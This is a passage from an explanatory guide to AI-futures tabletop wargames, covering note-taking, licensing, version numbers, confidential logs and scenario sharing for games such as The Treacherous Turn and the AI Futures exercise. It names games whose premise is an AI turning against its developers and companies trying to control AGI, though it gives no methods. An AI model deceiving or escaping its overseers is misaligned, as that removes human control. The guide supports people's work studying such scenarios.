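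A facilitator can't write all of this down while running the game, so somebody else should take notes. RAND used standardised note-taking in the 26 games behind its report on AI's economic effects, which makes sessions with different players easier to compare. Players can help by writing their actions on numbered cards for the note-taker to collect.

### Licences, versions and confidentiality

The licence sets out what other people may do with the pack. Sentient Futures invites readers to use its materials for their own animal games, but doesn't make clear whether they can publish an altered version. A standard licence would settle this. For example, the Creative Commons Attribution licence lets anyone copy and change a work, even commercially, as long as they credit the creator and say what they changed. RAND is much stricter with its reports on AI games. It allows noncommercial use, but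 requires permission to use the reports commercially or post copies online.

Copyright generally protects a game's text and artwork but not its method of play, so a designer can usually reuse another game's rule by describing it in new words. Crediting the original game is still polite and helps readers trace where the rule came from.

Version numbers matter even for small corrections. Three weeks after publishing the version 1.1 fixes for The Treacherous Turn, iris lemony (2023) announced in *Quick fix* that version 1.2 of the accessible rulebook restored a missing page 19. If a group misunderstood a rule in May 2023, the version number would show whether their rulebook included that page. The game's download files also have dates in their names, which show that the current rules and starter scenario are from 27 August 2023.

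Confidentiality is harder to protect when organisers match roles to expertise. If a log shows that the Pentagon player refused to obey the President, and only one guest had worked at the Pentagon, readers can identify that person. The organiser can avoid this by giving some people unfamiliar roles or by merging several roles in the public log. It is best to agree on the rules before the game, because a player who thinks a session is private may be upset to find their secret moves published online. The facilitator can keep a full private log and let players remove identifying details before publishing a shorter one. The facilitator should mark any omissions in the shorter log so that readers don't mistake a deleted action for inaction.

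### Where people share scenarios

The Treacherous Turn relies on its community to share scenarios. Its rules are free to download. When Kokotajlo announced the game, he suggested that people with a view about how AGI will arrive, how companies will try to control it and how governments will regulate it could turn that view into a scenario and post it on the game's Discord server for other groups to play. Sharing this way is very easy, but a chat server is a poor archive because a newcomer may not find last year's best scenario or know whether anyone has tested it.

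LGP, a group that promotes tabletop exercises, has a collection called Scenario Trove that people can search by industry, type of risk and a rating from LGP's review. Each scenario has a guide for running it. The scenarios come from LGP's generator, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a group has played one and found that it works. It would help if every entry linked to the logs of past games.

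Open-source code lets others see how a simulation works and change it. Hogan and Brennen released the code for Snow Globe with their paper, and the makers of the single-player election game invite programmers to submit changes. A designer could change one line of a prompt and publish the exact difference between the two versions, which isn't possible when the rules are in a facilitator's head. But code is less useful for games between people, where the facilitator still has to decide what would happen if, say, a President ignored the Supreme Court.

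The AI Futures exercise is the hardest to copy, though it has inspired many other games. In the comments on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, someone interested in building the online version asked for a write-up of the rules because the AI 2027 website had "precious little mechanical information". In 2026, a reader of the proposal to improve The Endgame guessed that the rules were ready for publication and asked Kokotajlo for them.

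No official rulebook seems to be public as of October 2026. The AI Futures Project still sends people who want to run the exercise to its request form. This may help the project ensure that facilitators are competent, but it also makes results harder to compare. The Munich and Montréal groups both based their games on AI 2027, but one planned ten-minute turns and the other half-hour turns, and their starting dates were nine months apart. Without public rules, a reader can't tell which of these choices the project recommends.

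Someone involved in the 2026 session encouraged readers to make their own variants, and the AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to AI 2027, though that offer is for a written story, not a game. Sentient Futures' pack is probably the best public starting point for a game in the style of the original, because its makers had played the original and got early advice from the AI Futures Project. They haven't published a list of what they changed, so users can't be sure which rules come from the original.
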